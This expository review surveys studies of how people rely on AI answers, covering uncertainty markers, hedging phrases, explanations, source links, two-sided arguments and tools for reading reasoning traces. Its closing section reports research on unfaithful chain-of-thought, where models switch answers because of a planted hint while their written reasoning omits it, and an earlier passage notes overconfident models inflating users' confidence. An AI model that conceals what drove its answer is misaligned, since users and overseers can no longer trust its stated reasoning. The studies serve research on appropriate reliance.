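The experiment can't show which kind of marking is best, because the shading used token probabilities while the bar and the diagram used the model's own estimates, so the numbers differed along with the layout. The researchers argue that each format needs its own method, and they compared the displays to remove obvious conflicts. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and because the replies were prewritten, participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. Agreement rose by less than six points, and it was one of many outcomes the researchers tested.

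### Expressing doubt in words

Kim and colleagues expressed uncertainty with phrases instead of the numbers Villavicencio and colleagues used. Kim's team asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some people, half the replies included a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

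People who saw first-person expressions of doubt agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw the replies with no doubt expressed. Impersonal expressions of doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers chose at random which replies expressed doubt, so the doubt couldn't indicate which replies were wrong. But people could use other sources, and the expressions of doubt may have helped by prompting some of them to look elsewhere or think again. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the gain to people accepting fewer wrong replies, though they still accepted some. In everyday use, people would presumably learn to ignore doubt expressed at random, so a real system has to express it mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

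It is unclear why these phrases reduced agreement when the red bar did not. A phrase inside a sentence is harder to overlook than a bar below the text. The later study's participants were also already wary of AI before they saw any uncertainty, so a warning could do less to help them.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", although the two phrases mean almost the same thing. It was also 68% for the neutral "I would answer it's". A designer who picks phrases by intuition could easily misjudge how much doubt they convey.

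### Long explanations and misplaced confidence

When a reply contains no such phrase, readers have to judge its reliability from the rest of the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Across the experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They could not see the probability the model assigned to the answer.

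The researchers then compared the two sets of estimates by their area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones gives 1.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
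| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached readers through the text. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

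In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some readers saw no explanation, just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. The medical replies about dupilumab and Benadryl were both two full paragraphs long, and on this evidence their length alone could have made them more convincing.

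Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the probability was low. In these cases, readers' confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even so, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As with the income predictions, knowing which answers were doubtful did not help people choose better ones. Kim's participants, by contrast, could consult other sources.

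### Whether newer models know when they are wrong

Matching words to probabilities only works if the probabilities track the model's errors. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini and make fewer mistakes, but a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models still sound confident by default and can't reliably express uncertainty. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), which reviews research up to March 2026, reports more mixed findings. In one study of fact-checking in several languages, smaller models were less accurate but expressed more confidence, while larger ones tended to hedge more appropriately. In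 another, leading models had trouble recognising medical questions that had no answer.

This suggests that calibration may improve with model size, but not that it is good enough for a particular medical use. A hospital would have to test the model it plans to use on the kinds of questions its patients ask. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) linked phrases to levels of confidence. A language model wrote the same answer in dozens of ways, from highly confident to refusing to reply, and people labeled the results.

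An overconfident model can also affect how confident people are in their own judgement. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in themselves followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident AI remained more confident after they no longer had it.

### What readers want to know about a doubtful passage

A mark shows readers where to look but not what might be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of language models to read generated texts about people, historical events and science, and to highlight anything they doubted. They highlighted single dates, whole sentences and entire passages on unfamiliar subjects. Sometimes two statements seemed to conflict, as when one reader wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Shading individual words would not express this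 doubt, since each date might look fine by itself.

The readers wanted to know why a passage might be wrong and where its claims came from. They needed background and definitions on unfamiliar subjects before they could tell whether a claim was suspicious. Several wanted to see the most doubtful passages first, with details available on request. The readers did not plan to check everything, and weighed how much a detail mattered against the time and effort needed to check it. A date was worth a quick web search, but a reader might just keep a minor doubt in mind without checking it.

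Mei and colleagues built U-Lens around these requests. It lists doubtful passages in order of priority, and selecting one opens a card that explains what could be wrong and suggests how to check it. To rank most of the passages, the researchers trained a small statistical model to recognise patterns in token probabilities that tend to accompany unsupported claims. They used 7,059 examples from 150 generated texts, which another language model labelled according to whether web searches supported them. Training on these labels is a sensible way to reduce the confusion between doubtful facts and doubtful wording, though the labels could be wrong.

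Eighteen people then checked one text with U-Lens and another with plain labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could check five statements in each text. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that were right, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes rather than 29 and reported less mental effort.

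U-Lens clearly helped people find statements worth checking, but it is less clear whether it helped them judge those statements correctly. They were right about 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small group. Nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens contained an error, yet they misjudged more than a quarter of them.

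These figures cover only the statements that people chose to check. Some participants admitted they read the unmarked text less carefully, and one said there was "no way" he would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. Another, when he had time, checked the unmarked parts for anything the system had missed.

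## Fact-checking help that presents both sides

Readers who used U-Lens knew where to look for errors, but they still misjudged more than a quarter of the statements they checked. One way to help people judge is to show them the case for each possible answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people who had to decide whether claims were true. When the AI was wrong, people who read arguments for both verdicts judged 56% of the claims correctly, compared with 35% for people who read an argument for the AI's verdict alone. But when the AI was right, people who read both arguments did worse, judging 73% correctly compared with 87%.

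### Asking why this rather than that

Much of the case for explaining an answer by comparison comes from computer scientist Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) summarise his account in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A person who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the "fact") and Q is the alternative the person expected (the "foil"). Someone who asks why a bank refused her a loan wants to know what made the difference between refusal and approval, and doesn't need a list of everything the bank considered.

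This kind of answer is shorter than a full explanation, and the question shows what the person has misunderstood or what the system got wrong. When Laksa's users asked why their place was not "library", they were already naming the faulty input.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the output. If x is the applicant's record and f(x) is the decision, the program looks for

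the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Buçinca and colleagues point out that people often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones. A doctor who asks why a system recommends treatment P rather than Q wants a contrastive explanation, which compares the two treatments for the same patient. A counterfactual explanation would describe a slightly different patient for whom the system would recommend Q. The distinction matters less when there are only two possible outputs, as with a loan application, because the change that would have led to approval also explains the refusal.

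### A loan decided by one missed payment

Suppose a lender approves a loan if

2 × income in thousands − 15 × missed payments ≥ 50

An applicant with an income of $40,000 and three recorded missed payments scores 80 − 45 = 35, so the lender refuses her. With two missed payments she would score 80 − 30 = 50 and get the loan. If she knows that one of the three records is false, comparing the two scores shows her that the error caused the refusal. Glenn Rodríguez needed other prisoners' results to learn that question 19 had decided his case. The EU's top court has suggested that telling people how different data would have changed their result could satisfy the right to an explanation of a credit profile.

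The lender could also truthfully tell her that she would have qualified with an income of $47,500. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the designers weigh one missed payment against $7,500 of income. If she saw only the message about income, she would not learn that the false record mattered.

A counterfactual explanation can also point to a correct input when the error is in another. If the three missed payments are real but the lender has recorded her income as $40,000 instead of $48,000, her true score is 96 − 45 = 51, so she was again denied the loan because of an error. She would check the wrong input if the message mentioned only missed payments. A counterfactual explanation is therefore safest next to a list of the inputs, so that she can also check the facts it leaves out.

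Contrasts may also be a poor way to learn how a system works in general. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed over 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations, then tested how well they understood it. People who learned why the system had acted as it did understood it better than people who learned why it had not done something else. This is probably because a "why not" answer covers only the condition that failed. The applicant above could learn that a third missed payment ruled her out and still not know how the lender counts income. But the study tested understanding of the system, and someone disputing a single decision may need to know only which condition failed.

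### Predicting the answer a person had in mind

The obvious alternative to refusing a loan is approving it, but when there are many possible answers, a program has to predict which one the user expected. Buçinca and colleagues built a program to do this. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The researchers trained a small model on choices other people had made without help, and used it to predict the most tempting wrong answer.

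For Natalie, the AI recommended pilates and noted that many people would choose resistance training. It explained that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and that people can do it indoors in groups. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with help and then five more alone. Scores on the last five, adjusted for scores on the first five, measured how much participants had learned.

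| Help during the middle 14 tasks | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% |
| Contrast with the choice the person had just made | 43% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Only the contrast with the likely human choice did significantly better than the one-sided explanation. The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the AI groups. The tests came straight after the practice, so the improvement may not last.

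Better skills should help people catch errors later, since they need to know something about the task to overrule an AI sensibly. But the contrast was less suited to catching the AI's mistakes as they happened. The researchers made the AI wrong on about 29% of the tasks. On those tasks, it recommended the most tempting wrong answer and compared it with the next most tempting wrong answer, so anyone choosing between the two exercises on the screen would have been wrong, however carefully they weighed them.

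### Claims argued from both sides

This problem doesn't arise when a claim is either true or false, because arguments for both verdicts always include one for the right answer. Si and colleagues used claims that people had written, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool other people. Checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. They split 80 online workers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true.

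One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs a search program found in Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why it considered the claim true or false. A fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one for each verdict, without being told which verdict ChatGPT favoured. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

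| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Here, the "AI's verdict" means the verdict in the one-sided explanation, even for groups who never saw that explanation. When the verdict was wrong, people did worse with the one-sided explanation than with no help. Two-sided arguments removed this harm, but people who saw them did only slightly better than chance.

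Two-sided help also lowered accuracy by 14 points when the AI was right, which it was on 78% of the claims. At that rate, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones would lead people to correct about 5 more of the AI's wrong verdicts per 100 claims, but also to reject about 11 more of its right ones. The change would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than 40% of the time. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

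The two-sided arguments don't seem to have made people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. If we count every answer that differed from the AI's verdict as a flag, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.74 with the one-sided explanation, 0.76 with both sides, and 0.91 with the Wikipedia paragraphs. These figures are rough, because the groups were small and two of the three never saw the verdict we count them as flagging. But they suggest that two-sided help mainly stopped people from following the AI.

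The participants' comments help explain this. In about 42% of cases, people shown arguments for both sides said they had judged by which was stronger or more convincing. This works when the argument for the wrong side is obviously weak. For example, one true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by citing proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had visited, and by treating Neptune's 14 moons as evidence against "more than 13".

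For other claims, readers had no basis for choosing between the two arguments. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT said he ranked third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it, and attributed both rankings to Wikipedia. He ranks fifth, but a reader who doesn't follow baseball couldn't tell, because both arguments were worded just as confidently.

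Reading the Wikipedia paragraphs would have helped with such a claim, but it took people 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation. ChatGPT had also written its explanations from those paragraphs, so they were not an independent check. Its verdicts were right 80% of the time when the paragraphs contained all the evidence needed, but only 68% of the time when some was missing. People who relied on the same paragraphs were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

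Current models should make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but they may also argue better for the wrong side, which would make it harder for people to judge a claim by which argument seems stronger.

### Whether the explanation lets people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people do better than they or the AI would alone only to the extent that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze like those in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, where checking a route the AI has drawn is much quicker than finding one.

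Explanations like this can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who can sort 80% of images into the right category and an AI that sorts only 10% correctly. If the AI's explanations always let her tell when it is right, she can accept those answers and do the rest herself, getting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

The same kind of explanation can make an AI's answer easy to check on one task and be useless on another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, she still has to read the rest of the review, which in Fok and Weld's example ends by calling the film terrible.

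They support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. In 21 others, the explanations did not allow verification, and the team did not beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The team beat both in the remaining three, but in those cases people did about as well with just the AI's answer and confidence.

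The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. For questions about long texts, for example, they said that an interactive argument allowed it but a written one did not. That may well be true, but a fairer test would measure how long people need to check an answer, and do so before anyone knows whether the explanation helped.

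Predictions about people are a harder test because there may be nothing to check. Nobody can look up today whether a prisoner will reoffend. If two loan applicants have identical records, one may repay and the other default, and no explanation based on those records can show which. In Fok and Weld's list, none of the studies of reoffending or loan decisions found that explanations helped people do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Doctors choosing a treatment for sepsis face a similar problem, and the study of that task found no such benefit either.

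People can still check parts of such a prediction. Rodríguez could show that the answer to question 19 was false, although he could not have shown that he would behave well in prison. Showing the inputs may therefore help someone catch an error even when nobody can verify the prediction. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that an explanation may sometimes reveal a glaring flaw, such as a lung cancer model basing its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. But they warn that a model can be right for a bad reason, so a person who sees the flaw may reject a correct answer.

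Law school questions are a difficult case for Fok and Weld's classification, which lists the explanations Bansal and colleagues used for these questions as not allowing verification. Yet in Cohen and colleagues' study, students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations of such questions did better than the AI. Those explanations may have made the reasoning easier to check, which would fit the theory but would also mean that we can't call a task hard to check without looking at the particular explanation.

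The fact-checking results fit fairly well. The evidence was available, but it could be spread over ten paragraphs of about 190 words each. People who read these paragraphs judged 73% of the claims correctly, but would have got 78% right by copying ChatGPT's verdicts. The arguments for and against the claim about Joe Torre were quick to read, but neither let readers check his rank.

### Sources and contradictions

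If being able to check an answer is what matters, links to sources should help more than explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Its replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

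| Shown with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. People shown only sources were more accurate in both cases, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit when Theta was wrong.

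Even with sources alone, people missed more than two-thirds of Theta's errors. One reason is that the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were tempting. Another is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference.

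Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that could alert readers to the error. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. It then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would mean that roughly half live in Brazil. People who saw a contradictory explanation were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent explanation of a wrong answer.

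The contradictions arose by chance when Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain the wrong answers. They appeared on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. But Si and colleagues found something similar. When people with a one-sided explanation correctly rejected its verdict, about 41% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then named the Massachusetts town where he died and the New York cemetery where he was buried.

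Contradictions are easy to check for because the reader needs only the text on the screen. But nine of Theta's 12 wrong explanations had none, so this check would have missed most of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions, which might help readers who would otherwise skim past them.

### Evidence on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the sources easier to reach. They gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents that opened on the same screen. 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The tasks differed in other ways, so the layout may not explain all of the difference from Kim's participants.

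The researchers also compared two kinds of explanation. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. A third group saw only the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when it was right | Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong |
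|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. *Show me the evidence* is also a chapter of Jingyi Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis's comparison of the two kinds of explanation is the same experiment.

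Some participants found explanations of the AI's uncertainty confusing, though these had seemed promising because they could tell readers what might be wrong as well as how doubtful the verdict was. One example shows why. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it, and the AI was 31% certain that this was false. One document was headed "No, a professor didn't say" this. The explanation counted the heading as evidence against the claim, then quoted part of the same heading, without the "No", as evidence for it. A reader with the document open could see the omission.

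Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents may be why the verdict explanations did not cause the overreliance that Si and colleagues had found. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of access from the effect of the task. The task let people reject a verdict by asking for more research, which is easier than deciding that the opposite is true.

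In the two groups given an explanation, 55% and 57% of people opened all the documents, compared with 83% of people without one. The explanations saved effort without measurably increasing overreliance in this study, but a selective explanation might be more likely to mislead people when the documents are longer.

In early trials, the researchers asked people to judge whether a claim was true, and some read the evidence in the documents and ignored the AI. So the researchers instead asked people to decide whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit.

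The researchers had also removed the names of the documents' sources so that familiar names would not sway people, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants still wanted to know where it came from, and some looked for clues in the formatting and language. One reported usually siding with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Nothing on the screen identified the sources, so the numbers alone must have made them seem respectable.

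## Reasoning steps shown by language models

Readers in the fact-checking experiments could compare an AI's verdict with documents, but someone who asks a chatbot to solve a word problem or a logic puzzle can often check the answer only against the steps the chatbot shows. Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

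People use reasoning traces in two ways. One is to check whether the steps support the answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model calculating the number of years between the Hubble Space Telescope's launch and 2025. The model gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts that from 2025. A reader who knows that Hubble was launched in 1990 can reject the answer as long as the steps are readable, even if the model didn't actually reach it this way.

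People can also use the stated reasoning to learn what produced the answer, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Suppose a student tells a model that his professor favours answer B. The model picks B because of this remark but writes a derivation without mentioning it. The student may find a mistake in the derivation, but he can't learn from it that the remark decided the answer. Similarly, if a language model had rated Eric Loomis and left his sex out of its stated reasoning, he still wouldn't have known whether his sex had counted against him.

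### Finding a wrong step in a short solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Jaewoo Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well people find a wrong step in solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote in six formats. The problems were arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several facts. The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted one error in each of 42 solutions to nine of them. Each error was either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

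Fifty people took part. In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. For each solution, they picked the step they thought contained the error, or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine". At the end, they voted for the format they found most helpful overall.

| Format | What the reader sees | Votes | Picked the right step | False alarms |
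|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | One step after another | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template applied to the problem | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |
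| Self-consistency | Several solutions combined by vote | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | An answer without a request for steps | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |

The other five people saw no difference or weren't sure. Self-consistency has more judgements because people judged its solutions separately.

The percentages for picking the right step leave out people who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". Among everyone who saw a faulty solution, 88% picked the right step with plain text, 73% with Least-to-Most and 50% with Plan-and-Solve, so Least-to-Most is no longer close behind plain text.

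People noticed errors about equally often in every format, flagging between 92% and 96% of the faulty solutions, counting "I cannot determine" as a flag. The rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because a chatbot user usually sees only one solution to a problem. The participants saw the same problem six times, so a faulty solution could stand out by disagreeing with the others.

The differences in false alarms are small in absolute terms. Plan-and-Solve produced five and plain text two, from 26 correct solutions each, and a gap of three could easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the gap in finding the faulty step, which 21 of 24 people found in plain text and only 12 of 24 in Plan-and-Solve.

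Lim and colleagues suggest that structure can hide errors or draw attention to the wrong place. Another possible explanation is that the planted errors were harder to find in some formats. Each format had its own text, so the researchers couldn't plant exactly the same error in all six. Of the 21 people who found the faulty step in plain text, ten also named the right type of error, but none of the 12 who found it in Plan-and-Solve did, so the Plan-and-Solve errors may have been less clear-cut. The researchers also planted errors in the factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because the other formats were hard to edit cleanly. The results for these two formats therefore come partly from a different task.

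### What people liked and what they could do

The vote measured people's overall impression after three tasks, only one of which was about finding errors. The other two asked them to identify the important steps and to say how far they would rely on the solution. Plan-and-Solve was the preferred format, but its two-vote lead doesn't mean much. The clearer result is that votes did not predict performance. Plan-and-Solve and Least-to-Most were about equally popular, yet people were much better at finding the faulty step in Least-to-Most.

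People judged some of the formats' strengths correctly. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, plain text got the most votes (16). But when they asked which format helped people evaluate a solution critically instead of accepting it, Least-to-Most got the most votes (also 16). People may have felt more critical with Least-to-Most because they doubted more of what they read, including correct solutions.

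Structured reasoning did not make the important steps obvious either. When people picked the step that led most directly to the answer, their agreement was 0.30 for plain text, 0.26 for Plan-and-Solve and 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Plain text also got the highest ratings for ease of understanding and for how much people would rely on it, which could be a disadvantage if the answer is wrong. People said they were more likely to verify a direct answer than any other format, so readable steps may lead them to skip a check they would otherwise have made. In the medical experiment, people who saw uncertainty marked on each reasoning step also opened fewer sources.

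The participants were student volunteers, recruited in classes that one of the researchers taught and paid with gift cards. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and the problems were easy enough that GPT-5 had solved every one in all six formats. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, because the model may build the rest of the solution around them. Participants also read the steps in GPT-5's reply, not its full internal trace, which OpenAI does not show. The study is decent evidence for presenting a short worked answer as plain steps, but it provides little evidence about reading a long trace.

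### Splitting up and summarising long traces

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that wrote over 15,000 tokens on average to answer maths questions. Such long reasoning traces contain false starts and repeated checks as well as the steps that lead to the answer. When Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to diagnose an example trace, several complained that it was too long or that they couldn't connect its conclusions to its premises. Some looked first at the model's plan, others at its key assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself.

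ReTrace is designed to make long reasoning traces easier to read. It splits a trace at the line breaks, and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking or revising it, and giving the final answer. Gemini also divides each phase into smaller parts and briefly summarizes every phase and part. The user sees the summaries as blocks or along a timeline and can click through to the original words, but ReTrace doesn't mark any step as wrong.

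Eighteen people each used ReTrace's blocks, its timeline and the raw text, with a different problem for each. They wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy with ReTrace than with the raw text, and found the blocks significantly less work. They also estimated far more accurately how much of the trace the model had spent on checking, but this barely tested their understanding because ReTrace displayed the figure. All but one preferred ReTrace to the raw text.

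ReTrace didn't make participants better at judging whether the model's answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room to improve. One was to work out how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Most people can do that faster than they can read any trace. So we don't know whether ReTrace would help someone who couldn't easily solve the problem alone.

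The participants did learn something about how the model worked. In two of the three traces, checking and revision took up 65% and 88% of the steps, and several people were surprised by how often the model went back over its work. Some trusted it less after seeing this, but most said that understanding the process made them more confident. Neither reaction reliably indicates whether the answer is right, because a model can make the same mistake each time it checks.

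### Flagging the doubtful steps automatically

Chen and colleagues went further and built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags possible errors. It processes a trace in several stages:

1. It treats each sentence as a step. GPT-5 labels the step's role, such as planning or computing, and decides whether it makes a claim that can be true or false.
2. For each checkable step, GPT-5 identifies the earlier steps it depends on.
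3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence. ReasonDiag flags the step if the sources contradict it, conflict with each other or don't exist.
4. GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formal logic, and a separate program called a solver tests whether the step follows. Even a small unstated assumption can trigger a flag.

The user then sees the steps along a line, with the flagged ones in red and arcs showing which later steps depend on them. A second view groups the steps under short summaries written by a language model, and a third shows the original text. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence against it or the premises it depends on.

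To test the flags, the researchers had people label the errors in 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, if 10 of a trace's 100 checkable sentences were wrong, the tool would flag 8 of them and about 18 correct sentences. GPT-5 with a simple instruction to look for errors found only 66% of them, but 43% of its flags were correct.

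The researchers accepted false flags because a missed error could send the user back to searching the whole trace. This makes sense if users check each flag, though they would still miss one error in five unless they also read the unmarked steps. Some U-Lens users admitted reading unmarked text less carefully.

A false flag can also cause others. In one trace, a step correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers equals the difference between two triangular numbers. The web search found a related but different claim, and ReasonDiag treated this as evidence that the step was false. It then flagged a run of 18 steps that depended on that step. About 44% of the tool's false flags came from earlier flags in this way. The arcs help users trace such a run back to one step, but they still need to know enough mathematics to see that the step is right.

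Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. One participant, a mathematics student, followed the red path back from the answer to a 97-step calculation and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another, looking at a baseball question, noticed that the model had recalled some statistics with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated them as settled a few steps later. Someone reading only the end of the trace would have seen no sign of that doubt.

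Participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. But Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors people found, and no participants did the same tasks with plain text for comparison. Given the results of Lim's experiment, high ratings are not enough to conclude that ReasonDiag helps people find more errors. One participant said it still took a "fair amount of reasoning" to work out why a step was wrong, and another could not follow the lines when too many crossed.

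A summary or a flag is also model output, so it can be wrong. Felder and colleagues acknowledge this about their groupings and summaries, and link each one to the original steps so that users can check it. But a reader who relies on the summaries to save time has little reason to check the steps behind one that looks fine.

### Whether the steps reveal what produced the answer

All of this concerns whether people can find a fault in the steps. To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they usually add the influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint may be a remark that a professor favours the option, or something in the question's metadata. The researchers keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option and look for an acknowledgement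 of the hint in the trace:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that a 2025 study by Anthropic found a rate of 25% for the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method mattered more than its size.

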